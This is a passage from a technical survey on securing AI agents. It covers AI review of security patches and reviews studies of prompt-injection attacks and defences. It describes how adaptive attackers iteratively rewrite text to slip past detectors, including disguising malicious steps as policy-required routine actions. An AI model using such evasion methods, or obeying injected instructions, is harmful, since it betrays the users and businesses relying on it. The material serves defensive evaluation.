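The study by Yang and colleagues is a weaker argument for replacing people with a model. It measured how many known bugs the agents found, but not how many of their other comments were wrong. The agents performed up to 25.5% worse on private company code. They also did worse on pull requests that fix bugs and on problems that depend on distant parts of the program, and an incomplete security patch can easily involve both. They rarely ran the code, and some relied on misleading descriptions of the change. A model that wrongly judges its patch complete will probably describe it as complete to the reviewing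 model.

The benchmark covers all kinds of bugs, and the evidence on security bugs is older or less favourable. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that GitHub's AI reviewer often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, though models have improved a lot since. According to flyingpenguin, the model graders in 1Password's more recent experiment also missed most of the patches that reintroduced a known bug. Giving people a model's comments may not help much either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

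A reviewing model would be more useful if it attacked the patch as well as reading it. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) notes that a model that judges a patch only by reading it usually misses problems that appear when the program runs, whereas replaying an exploit tests the fix directly. The model would need to devise new exploits, as the tool in *P2Patch* does, because the validation gate has already replayed the known one.

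### Delay against error

One argument for removing review is that a flaw stays open while its patch waits. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* says that applications built from many open-source components need a separate patch and release for each one, in sequence. If five components in a row each waited two days for a reviewer, the last patch would be ten days late. And if half of all approvals come without comment, some of that waiting adds no scrutiny.

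The case for keeping human review is that a reviewer may know about intended behaviour that the tests don't cover, such as which staff may see which orders, and that someone has to be accountable for the change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of respondents said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written pull request, twice the share who said so for a human-written one.

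The two costs can be compared for one flaw. Suppose that a patch for the shop's API has passed the validation gate, and assume that:

- without review, the patch goes live at once, and with review it waits two days;
- 20% of such patches leave the flaw open, close to the share that repaired only a symptom after the long fuzzing by Wang and colleagues;
- if the reviewer catches a bad patch, a correct one goes live two days later;
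- if nobody catches it, the flaw stays open for 60 days after the patch goes live.

The chance of a break-in then depends on how likely an attack is on each day that the flaw is open, and on how good the reviewer is:

| Daily chance of an attack | No review | Reviewer catches half of bad patches | Reviewer catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 10.0% |
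| 10% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 33.9% |

When an attack is unlikely on any given day, a reviewer who catches half of the bad patches makes the shop safer. Review delays the patch by two days but avoids an average of 0.20 × 0.50 × 58 = 5.8 days of exposure. A reviewer who catches one bad patch in ten avoids only about 1.2 days, so the shop would be slightly safer without that review. If the daily chance of an attack is above about 5%, even the better reviewer makes the shop less safe, because an attack is too likely during the delay.

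These conclusions depend on the assumptions. If the shop discovered a bad patch within ten days instead of 60, the two-day review would no longer be worthwhile. The comparison also ignores patches that fix the flaw but break something else, which were common in 1Password's experiment and are another reason to keep a reviewer. A reliable firewall rule would make waiting for review much safer, so a platform whose blocking works has less reason to skip it.

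### Approval by risk and gradual deployment

A company can set approval rules by risk class, so that some patches go live automatically and others wait for a person's approval. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

In comments to Help Net Security, GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira recommended ranking flaws by risk, based on evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can reach the flaw, and its importance to the business. This ranking helps to decide which flaws to fix first. It doesn't show which patches to trust, because it leaves out the risk that a patch is wrong, which is a reason to wait rather than hurry.

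The type of flaw is a better guide to which fixes can be approved automatically. Replacing a SQL query built by joining strings with a parameterised one is a good candidate, because the correct fix is well known and easy to recognise. Fixes to permission checks should go to a person, given the results from Al-Maamari and SecureFlag. Complex patches should too, preferably to someone with time to run the code.

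Developers may resist automatic approval even for simple changes. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) rated eight types of change that had passed automated checks, and for every type they were less willing to accept the AI-written version without further explanation. These ratings measure reluctance, not how often such changes are wrong.

Staged rollout limits the damage from a patch that breaks something. The shop might send 5% of requests to the patched version, watch for errors, and gradually increase the share. Automatic rollback restores the old version if errors rise. Both depend on visible symptoms, so neither would detect that tracking numbers are still exposed. During the first stage, 95% of requests still reach the vulnerable version, and a rollback brings the flaw back everywhere. The platform should therefore keep any firewall rule in place until the rollout is complete,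 and restore it after a rollback.

Another option is to deploy the patch at once and review it afterwards. Suppose the good reviewer from the example reads the live patch within two days and, if needed, a correct replacement follows two days later. The chance of a break-in falls to 0.6%, 4.9% or 13.4% in the three rows of the table, lower than with no review or with review in advance. However, customers encounter any broken behaviour before the reviewer does, so this approach works best with staged rollout and rollback. Reviewers also need discipline, because when they are busy they can easily postpone reading a patch that is already live and appears to work.

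## Experiments with adaptive attackers against prompt-injection detectors

Runtime blocking matters even more against prompt injection than against ordinary flaws, because often no patch is coming. In a large 2025 experiment, attackers who kept revising their text got past all four detectors in most test cases. Some newer defences and models resist attacks much better, although most of that evidence comes from their developers.

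### How a detector decides

A typical detector is a fine-tuned classifier, a small language model that its developer has trained further for one task. The developer collects harmless texts and known injections, labels each one, and adjusts the model until injections get high scores and harmless texts get low ones. For a new text x, the detector calculates a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the product applies a rule:

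block x if s(x) ≥ t; otherwise let it through.

Someone has to choose the threshold t. Suppose the shop's detector gives an attacker's email a score of 0.8 and gives 0.6 to a real customer's email that says "ignore my last message and send the parcel to my office". A threshold of 0.5 blocks both emails, 0.7 blocks only the attack, and 0.9 blocks neither. Because nearly all of its email is harmless, the shop needs a fairly high threshold to avoid turning away many more customers than attackers. But a high threshold also makes it easier for attackers to write emails that score below it.

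A detector learns from its training examples what past injections looked like. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that defenses should check whether the assistant's next action serves the user's request, rather than whether a text resembles a known injection, because an attacker can change the wording and keep the goal. In one of their examples, a detector had learned to look for imperative verbs, so the attacker got past it by turning a command into a noun phrase.

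### Propose, score, select, revise

An adaptive attacker needs a text that the assistant will follow and that the detector scores below t. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop that most such attacks share:

1. Propose several candidate texts.
2. Run each one against the defended system and score how close it came to the goal.
3. Select the most promising.
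4. Revise them in light of what happened, and start again.

The scoring step matters most. An attacker who learns only that a text failed is close to guessing. If a new wording lowers the detector's score from 0.97 to 0.91, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the detector still blocked the text. When Nasr and colleagues tested detectors, their automated search received both the detector's score and its verdict after each attempt.

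The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attacker. Gradient methods use a model's internal workings to calculate which changes of wording should help the attack. The team considers these methods unreliable against language models and tried them on only one defence. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model during the attack by rewarding its successes. In the search method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, a second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied set of the best. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per test case.

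The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote one text at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. The organisers didn't tell them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. The table gives the share of test cases in which an automated attack succeeded.

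| Approach | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers around the text | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | 100% |
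| | MELON | 95% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested them on different benchmarks and chose for each defence the attack it thought most likely to work. In addition, RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, rather than against prompt injection.

The four detectors are the closest to what closed-loop platforms sell. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and the academic PIGuard are fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, and anyone can download them. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, which makes it the most relevant to a company buying a commercial filter. Some of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the test of Model Armor was not fully independent, but they had little reason to make a Google product look bad.

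The team tested the detectors on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads messages, manages files and books travel. Each case pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. The static attack in the next table is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent finished.

| Detector | Static attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks finished, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
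|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard shows the danger of static tests most clearly, since it stopped the template every time and then failed in 71% of cases against the search. PromptGuard and Model Armor were weak from the start. With Gemini, they lowered the static attack's success by only four and two percentage points, so a buyer could have noticed the problem without an adaptive test. The model behind the detector matters too. GPT-5 Mini with no detector resisted the search better than Gemini did behind three of the four. (Protect AI appears to make GPT-5 Mini less safe, but the team left out some cases for that detector, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

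Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages. They often presented the attacker's task as a routine step that company policy required before the user's request could go ahead. A detector that blocked such messages would also block many real ones. The attacks still got through when the team combined several detectors. This is stronger evidence than Munirathinam's small test, in which the attacker tried to evade only one detector in the set.

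### People against the search

The human competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 cases, covering several defences and models. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The best human attack needed only about 50 queries.

This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each case while the search ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. For a company, the number of people who might try an attack therefore matters more than how good the average attacker is.

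The success rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated per submission or per case. In one case with GPT-5 Mini behind PromptGuard, about 1% of submissions succeeded. A vendor could truthfully say the system blocked 99% of attacks, even though people had defeated it.

Human attackers often did better with a detector in place. On the PromptGuard case, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the detector and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or the same people may have reused what had worked on the first.

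### Later tests

In June 2026, He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard. For each defence, they took the success rates of the best static attack and the best adaptive attack. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for the static attacks to 41.8% for the adaptive ones. With a small Llama model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

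Adaptation probably explains only part of the increase. The team measured static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases that it already knew to be vulnerable. Static attacks would probably also succeed more often on those 40. As in the earlier experiment, defences with low success rates for static attacks, including PIGuard, lost much of their advantage against adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks succeeded far less often than those in the earlier experiment, which used a much stronger model to write its attacks.

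*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested agents without a detector, which helps separate the model's contribution. The attacker saw what the agent did and whether the attack had succeeded, but received no numerical score from the target. On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded in 10.4% of cases, while four adaptive attackers had success rates between 42.9% and 84.1%.

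Adaptation made much less difference on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The static attack broke 4 of 97 cases, and the best adaptive attackers broke 6, with more than 500 attempts at each case. Switching from the Qwen model to Haiku would therefore prevent more successful attacks than any detector did in the 2025 experiment. But this test had no human attackers, and in 2025 human attackers found attacks that the search had missed.

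Damianakis and Psounis also warn against judging a defence only by the attack success rate. They cite the ASPIRE study, which counted the distinct vulnerabilities that remained after adding each of three defences. PIGuard lowered the attack success rate the most but removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked. Such a detector might barely slow an attacker who knows several methods.

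### Checking why the agent acts

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) presents a defense that examines an agent's actions instead of looking for suspicious text. When the agent is about to call a tool, AttriGuard runs the agent again on a version of the outside content with any commands weakened. If the agent still makes roughly the same call, AttriGuard lets it through. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the outside text was probably the cause, and AttriGuard blocks the original call.

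Suppose someone on the shop's staff asks the assistant to summarise today's emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the customer list elsewhere. The assistant would open the emails in both runs, because it needs to read them to write the summary. It would try to send the list only in the run where it read the full instruction, so AttriGuard would stop that call.

He, Zhu and colleagues adapted the search that Nasr and colleagues had used and gave it full knowledge of AttriGuard. The search succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5. Against the other defences in the comparison, it succeeded in 29.5% to 82.0% of cases. AttriGuard stopped every static attack, but it reduced the agent's ordinary performance by about 3% and roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

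This result is promising, but AttriGuard's designers ran the test themselves, and they acknowledge that the defence is "not provably robust". Most of the 12 defences in the 2025 experiment also looked strong in their designers' tests. AttriGuard also excludes attacks that work through text alone, such as persuading the shop's assistant to promise a refund, and attacks that occur when the user has told the agent to do whatever an outside document says. The shop's assistant comes close to the second exclusion, because it has to answer the same email that it must not obey.

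### Training the agent to resist

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the June comparison, instead trains the agent itself. An automated attacker first collects injections that work. The agent is then trained on them and learns to check whether each action serves the user's request.

The team tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases, with about 250 attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, simple attacks had already succeeded in these cases on an unprotected model. The table gives the share of cases in which the stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded.

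| Model | Before training | After training with PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The improvement is large, but the test was easier than the one in 2025. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions weren't tailored to PIPETTE. The same attack succeeded in 12.5% of cases against a Llama model trained with MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues ran a similar search with Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries, which succeeded against a larger MetaSecAlign model in 96% of cases. The smaller Llama model may have been too weak to carry out many of the attackers' tasks, but the gap is still a good reason not to compare PIPETTE's 10% with Model Armor's 90%.

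PIPETTE also suggests that a more successful attack tool may not give a closed-loop platform better training data. Two older attack tools supplied training data for Qwen3-4B. One succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and the other on 33.39%. After training on the more successful tool's attacks, the model failed in 19 of the 40 test cases under the attack that worked best against it, compared with 11 after training on the other tool's. That difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

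He, Wang and colleagues think the more successful tool mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else. A platform that retrains its detector on the attacks it has blocked could have the same problem. Its collection might grow by thousands of examples a week but include hardly any new methods. For the same reason, the number of attacks a vendor has tested is a poor measure of how well its detector will handle the next attack.

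### Repeated attempts

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the attack success rates given earlier for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred) to a test by the security company Gray Swan. The rates rise more slowly with the number of attempts, k, than 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.

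A mixture of easy and hard test cases can produce these rates. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of cases, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The overall success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt (0.63 × 7.5%), 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit these three figures too, and real cases are unlikely to divide so neatly.

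In this example, a company can't infer much about its own risk from the average. A hundred attempts would not help an attacker if the company's application resembles the resistant cases, but would almost guarantee success if it resembles the vulnerable ones. The company can find out which cases its application resembles only by testing it repeatedly.

The formula also doesn't account for attackers who revise the text after each failure, which may improve their odds on later attempts. Anthropic lists Gray Swan's benchmark separately from its tests of adaptive attackers, so the Opus 4.5 figures may not reflect much of this kind of learning.

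### What developers report

Newer models do much better in their developers' tests, though the tests have changed too.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
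| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.77% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect injection | 0.21% | – |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Gray Swan's comparison, in which the best model from another developer, Muse Spark, failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even so, if the scenarios were a random sample, 129 successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 2.3%.

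The setting can affect an agent's resistance to prompt injection more than the model does. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. An agent running the same model through a graphical interface, where it can click and type like a person, failed in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced this by about a quarter, to 57.1%.

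OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of attack queries the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The lower figure matches the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI created these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and trained Astra with the same approach, so the model's training resembled the test.

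An attacker with a 0.21% chance of success per attempt would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. The true figure could be lower if some cases are much harder than others, or higher if the attacker learns. OpenAI's per-query average isn't enough to tell which.

### How much a real attacker can learn

The main objection to the adaptive experiments is that they give attackers too much help. Outsiders who email the shop cannot see the detector's score, the assistant's reasoning or the tools it uses. They usually don't know which detector the shop has, and each failed attempt may alert someone. Damianakis and Psounis accept that their results "favor the attacker" for these reasons. He, Zhu and colleagues call their all-knowing attacker unlikely in practice and include it as a stress test.

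Several results suggest that attackers need less help than this objection assumes. The people in the 2025 competition never saw a detector's score or knew whether there was a detector, yet they succeeded in every case used to compare them with the search. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning, which the shop's attacker cannot. Tests of MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request, provide a more direct comparison. With a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with full details of how it worked.

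Attackers can also practise in private on PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, and see every score. One attempt with AutoPI takes about 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor, so 600 attempts take about six minutes. The attacker still has to guess which model the shop uses and what instructions the shop has given it, and an attack that works in private tests may fail on the real assistant.

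Rate limits help most when new identities are hard to get. In the 2025 experiment, half of the successful searches against Gemini behind Model Armor took 22 queries or fewer. If the shop blocked a sender after five failures, an attacker with five email addresses would have 25 tries. A chat window that required a verified account and a past purchase would be much harder to attack repeatedly. The shop can also give attackers less information by sending the same neutral reply whether the detector blocked an email or the assistant ignored the instruction.

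Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack requires because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. They argue that a defence that fails after a day on ordinary hardware is not secure. That is a sensible standard for a researcher who claims to have solved prompt injection, but a shop may only need a defence that sends most attackers elsewhere, and one that takes a day to beat might do that.

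The same team considers detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Its results support this view for PIGuard, which completely stopped the AgentDojo template, but hardly support it for PromptGuard and Model Armor. Results with other static attacks are just as uneven. In tests by He, Wang and colleagues for *PIPETTE*, PromptGuard with Qwen3-4B stopped every attack in two of five static sets but let 31% succeed in another. A company needs to test a detector on several kinds of simple attack before relying on it to stop even those. It also needs protection that doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, such as fixed rules outside the model.

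### The cost in lost work

A detector can also stop the agent from completing users' tasks. In the *PIPETTE* tests, one static attack disguised its instructions as part of the conversation between the user and the model. The attack succeeded in 46.19% of cases against the unprotected Qwen3-4B agent and in 0.24% when PromptGuard protected it. But the agent with PromptGuard completed 16.19% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.90% for the unprotected agent and 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE.

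The agent lost this work because PromptGuard discards the whole document or message when it finds an injection, including any information the user needed. When there was no attack, the agent with PromptGuard did as well as the unprotected one, finishing 62 of 97 tasks compared with 60. A company that measured performance only without attacks would therefore miss this loss.

Other detectors can make an agent finish fewer ordinary tasks even when there is no attack. In the 2025 experiment, Gemini finished 72 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without a detector and only 38 with either PIGuard or Protect AI. In the *PIPETTE* tests, Qwen3-4B showed no such loss with PIGuard, again finishing 62 tasks. The two teams may have set different thresholds or handled flagged text differently, and a buyer could easily get either result.

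The loss also makes PIGuard's resistance to the search less impressive, because a detector that blocks half of an agent's useful work will block some attacks simply by blocking so much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant detectors would keep their advantage at a threshold companies could accept.

Attackers can use this behaviour against the company. Suppose the shop's assistant reads product reviews when it answers questions. Anyone could post a review with an obvious injection, and the detector would discard the whole page of reviews each time a customer asked about that product. The assistant could then no longer answer the question, even though the attacker had stolen nothing. The shop could reduce the damage by checking each review separately and discarding only those the detector flags. Emails are harder, because a customer may forward a message without noticing that it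 contains an injection. If the shop discards the email, the customer gets no answer, so an employee has to read it.

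## Experiments on rules enforced outside the model

Out-of-band enforcement applies fixed rules in ordinary code, which limits what an attacker can gain by misleading the model. In experiments it has held up better than most detectors, but many of the tests used static attacks, and strict rules often block legitimate work too.

### One blocked call

A reference monitor is code that checks every request before it takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to 1972 and say the monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. Least privilege means a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Information-flow labels record how much to trust a piece of data and who may see it.

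The shop could combine all of these in a few rules:

```
allow get_order(customer)   if customer == sender
allow send_reply(to, text)  if to == sender
                            and sender may see all data in text
refuse everything else
```

Here "sender" is the customer whose address the mail server has verified, whatever name appears in the email. Suppose the malicious email comes from customer 311:

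1. The system labels the email's text as untrusted and sets the sender to 311.
2. The assistant requests customer 311's orders. The monitor allows this and labels the result as visible to customer 311.
3. The assistant follows the injected instruction and requests customer 502's orders. The monitor refuses, so the request never reaches the API.
4. The assistant receives an error message and goes back to the question about the parcel. The monitor checks the recipient and the data labels before the reply goes out.

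The labels are a second safeguard against the leak. If the assistant found customer 502's address elsewhere, such as in a shared notes file, the label on that address would stop the reply.

### CaMeL

Labels are harder to use once a model has read the data, because nobody can tell which input influenced which part of its output. A cautious system gives all of the model's output the label of the least trusted input the model has read. But the shop's assistant reads an untrusted email before every action, so a strict ban on actions influenced by untrusted text would block everything it does.

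CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by using two models. One receives only the trusted user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both before each tool call. If an employee asks for a summary of today's emails, a malicious email can distort the summary but can't add a step that sends the customer list elsewhere.

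According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

Developers of rival systems report larger losses in task completion. In a comparison on different tasks, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate work. *DRIFT* (2025) selected six AgentDojo tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an email with a to-do list, and CaMeL completed none of them. Such tasks are very difficult for CaMeL because its first model has to write the plan before any model reads the email.

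### Progent and its reproduction

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that sits between an existing agent and its tools. The monitor applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and refuses any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

This is risky because the model that proposes the changes reads untrusted text. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

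A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy refused. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, makes the comparison. Restricting messages from any recipient to Alice alone is automatic, but permission to use a new email tool needs approval.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent was set to approve every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% result therefore does not test the formal guarantee, which depends on someone refusing bad requests. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

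Progent also assumes that the user is honest. In the shop, the customer sets the assistant's task and may be the attacker, so a model that wrote rules from the malicious email might permit what the attacker asked for. The shop would have to write its own fixed rules, which Progent can give priority over the model's.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in both roles. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to get the policy-writing model to permit it. The table gives the attack success rates.

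| Tasks | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. It used a single handwritten template, whereas the search that beat the detectors could revise its text hundreds of times. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the template's milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The attacks on the last group of tasks failed even without a defence, so those results provide no evidence about Progent.

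Under attack, Progent reduced the share of users' tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss with GPT-4o, so the small model may have written poor rules. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a test of its own system, CoDA, against an attacker who knew the defence and kept adapting to it. The attacker beat the unprotected agents but never beat CoDA when it had the correct rules. When a language model chose the rules, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios. This suggests that attackers will concentrate on how the rules are written.

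### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

Fixed rules allow a test that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. The tester assumes the agent will make any harmful call the rules permit, then counts how many attacks remain possible. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine, uses this method and reports that its rules blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, depending on the model.

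The same engine blocked only 64.6% of 212 attacks on Toolathlon, a benchmark where the attacker's goals require tools that the user's task also needs. A simpler policy that restricts which tools the agent can use, but not how it uses them, blocked 32.4%. If the attacker cannot influence the rules, rewording these attacks cannot raise their success rate above the remaining 35.4%, which is a high limit but a firmer one than any detector offers.

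On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on meaning that a fixed rule cannot judge. In the shop, a reply to the right customer with a false delivery date would pass every check. Some rules were also looser than necessary; one specified which payment the agent could edit but not who should receive the money.

Tightening a rule can also block legitimate tasks. In the *Agent-Sentry* tests, some attacks sent data to a person whom legitimate tasks also needed to contact. Progent could stop those attacks only by forbidding that recipient, which broke the legitimate tasks too. On a benchmark with such cases, it blocked 97.7% of attacks, but only 69.2% of legitimate tasks succeeded.

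### Filtering the output

Software can also check the model's output against rules. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and revised the most promising ones. In April 2026, they reported more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, ranging from no defence to all defences combined.

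An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a model failed after 39 rounds. Warnings in the instructions failed after 49, and the most durable of the single defences that relied on the model failed after 277. Only the two configurations with an output filter held. The filter blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions, and the team reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (It describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so the exact total is unclear.)

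This result is narrow because the filter and the program that counted leaks both searched for exact strings, so the design nearly guaranteed zero recorded leaks. Both could have missed a secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. When the team combined all the other defences without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the scores were too low for any of them to include a complete secret. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind.

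The goal was also unusually easy to define, because the filter had all three secrets in advance and no legitimate reply needed them. In the shop, a customer's address must be kept secret from everyone except that customer, so the filter would have to check who will receive the reply.

Keeping secrets away from the model is safer. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which trusted code stores sensitive data and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. After the monitor approves an exact request, a separate program fills in the real data. The shop's assistant could then arrange a delivery without seeing the full address.

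On a data-leak benchmark, Ma and Schmid's design cut the share of cases with a leak from 94% to 3%. Faramesh, a competing defence, stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench but leaked as often as the unprotected agent, so blocking harmful actions does not by itself keep data private. Ma and Schmid's design also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed, from 70% to 61%.

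### Fixed rules and human approval

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compares warnings, detectors, fixed rules and human approval on 13 tasks. It uses both simulations and tests on real models, and the two sets of results should be considered separately.

In the simulations, every defence that relied only on warnings, marked text or a detector failed within 25 attempts. This result follows largely from an assumption that such defences weaken with each attempt. In a second simulation without that assumption, the failure rate for marked text, with or without a detector, was about 22% to 45%. Rules written for each task limited the persistent attacker to one task in 13. When the attacker fully controlled the model, three tasks in 13 failed, but none involved a severe action.

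The tests on real models used two open models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each defence was tested against 156 static attacks per model. The table separates attempts to carry out the attacker's instruction from successes.

| Defence | 1.5B model tries | Attack succeeds | 7B model tries | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
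| Marked text and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Careful checks on each call's details | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Rules written for each task | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |

The rules worked even though the models usually tried to obey the attacker. But the detector did better than the rules with the larger model, which contradicts the simulation's assumption about detectors. The detector might not outperform the rules against an adaptive attacker, which these tests did not include. The best rules also had an advantage, because they permitted exactly the actions the scoring program counted as authorised.

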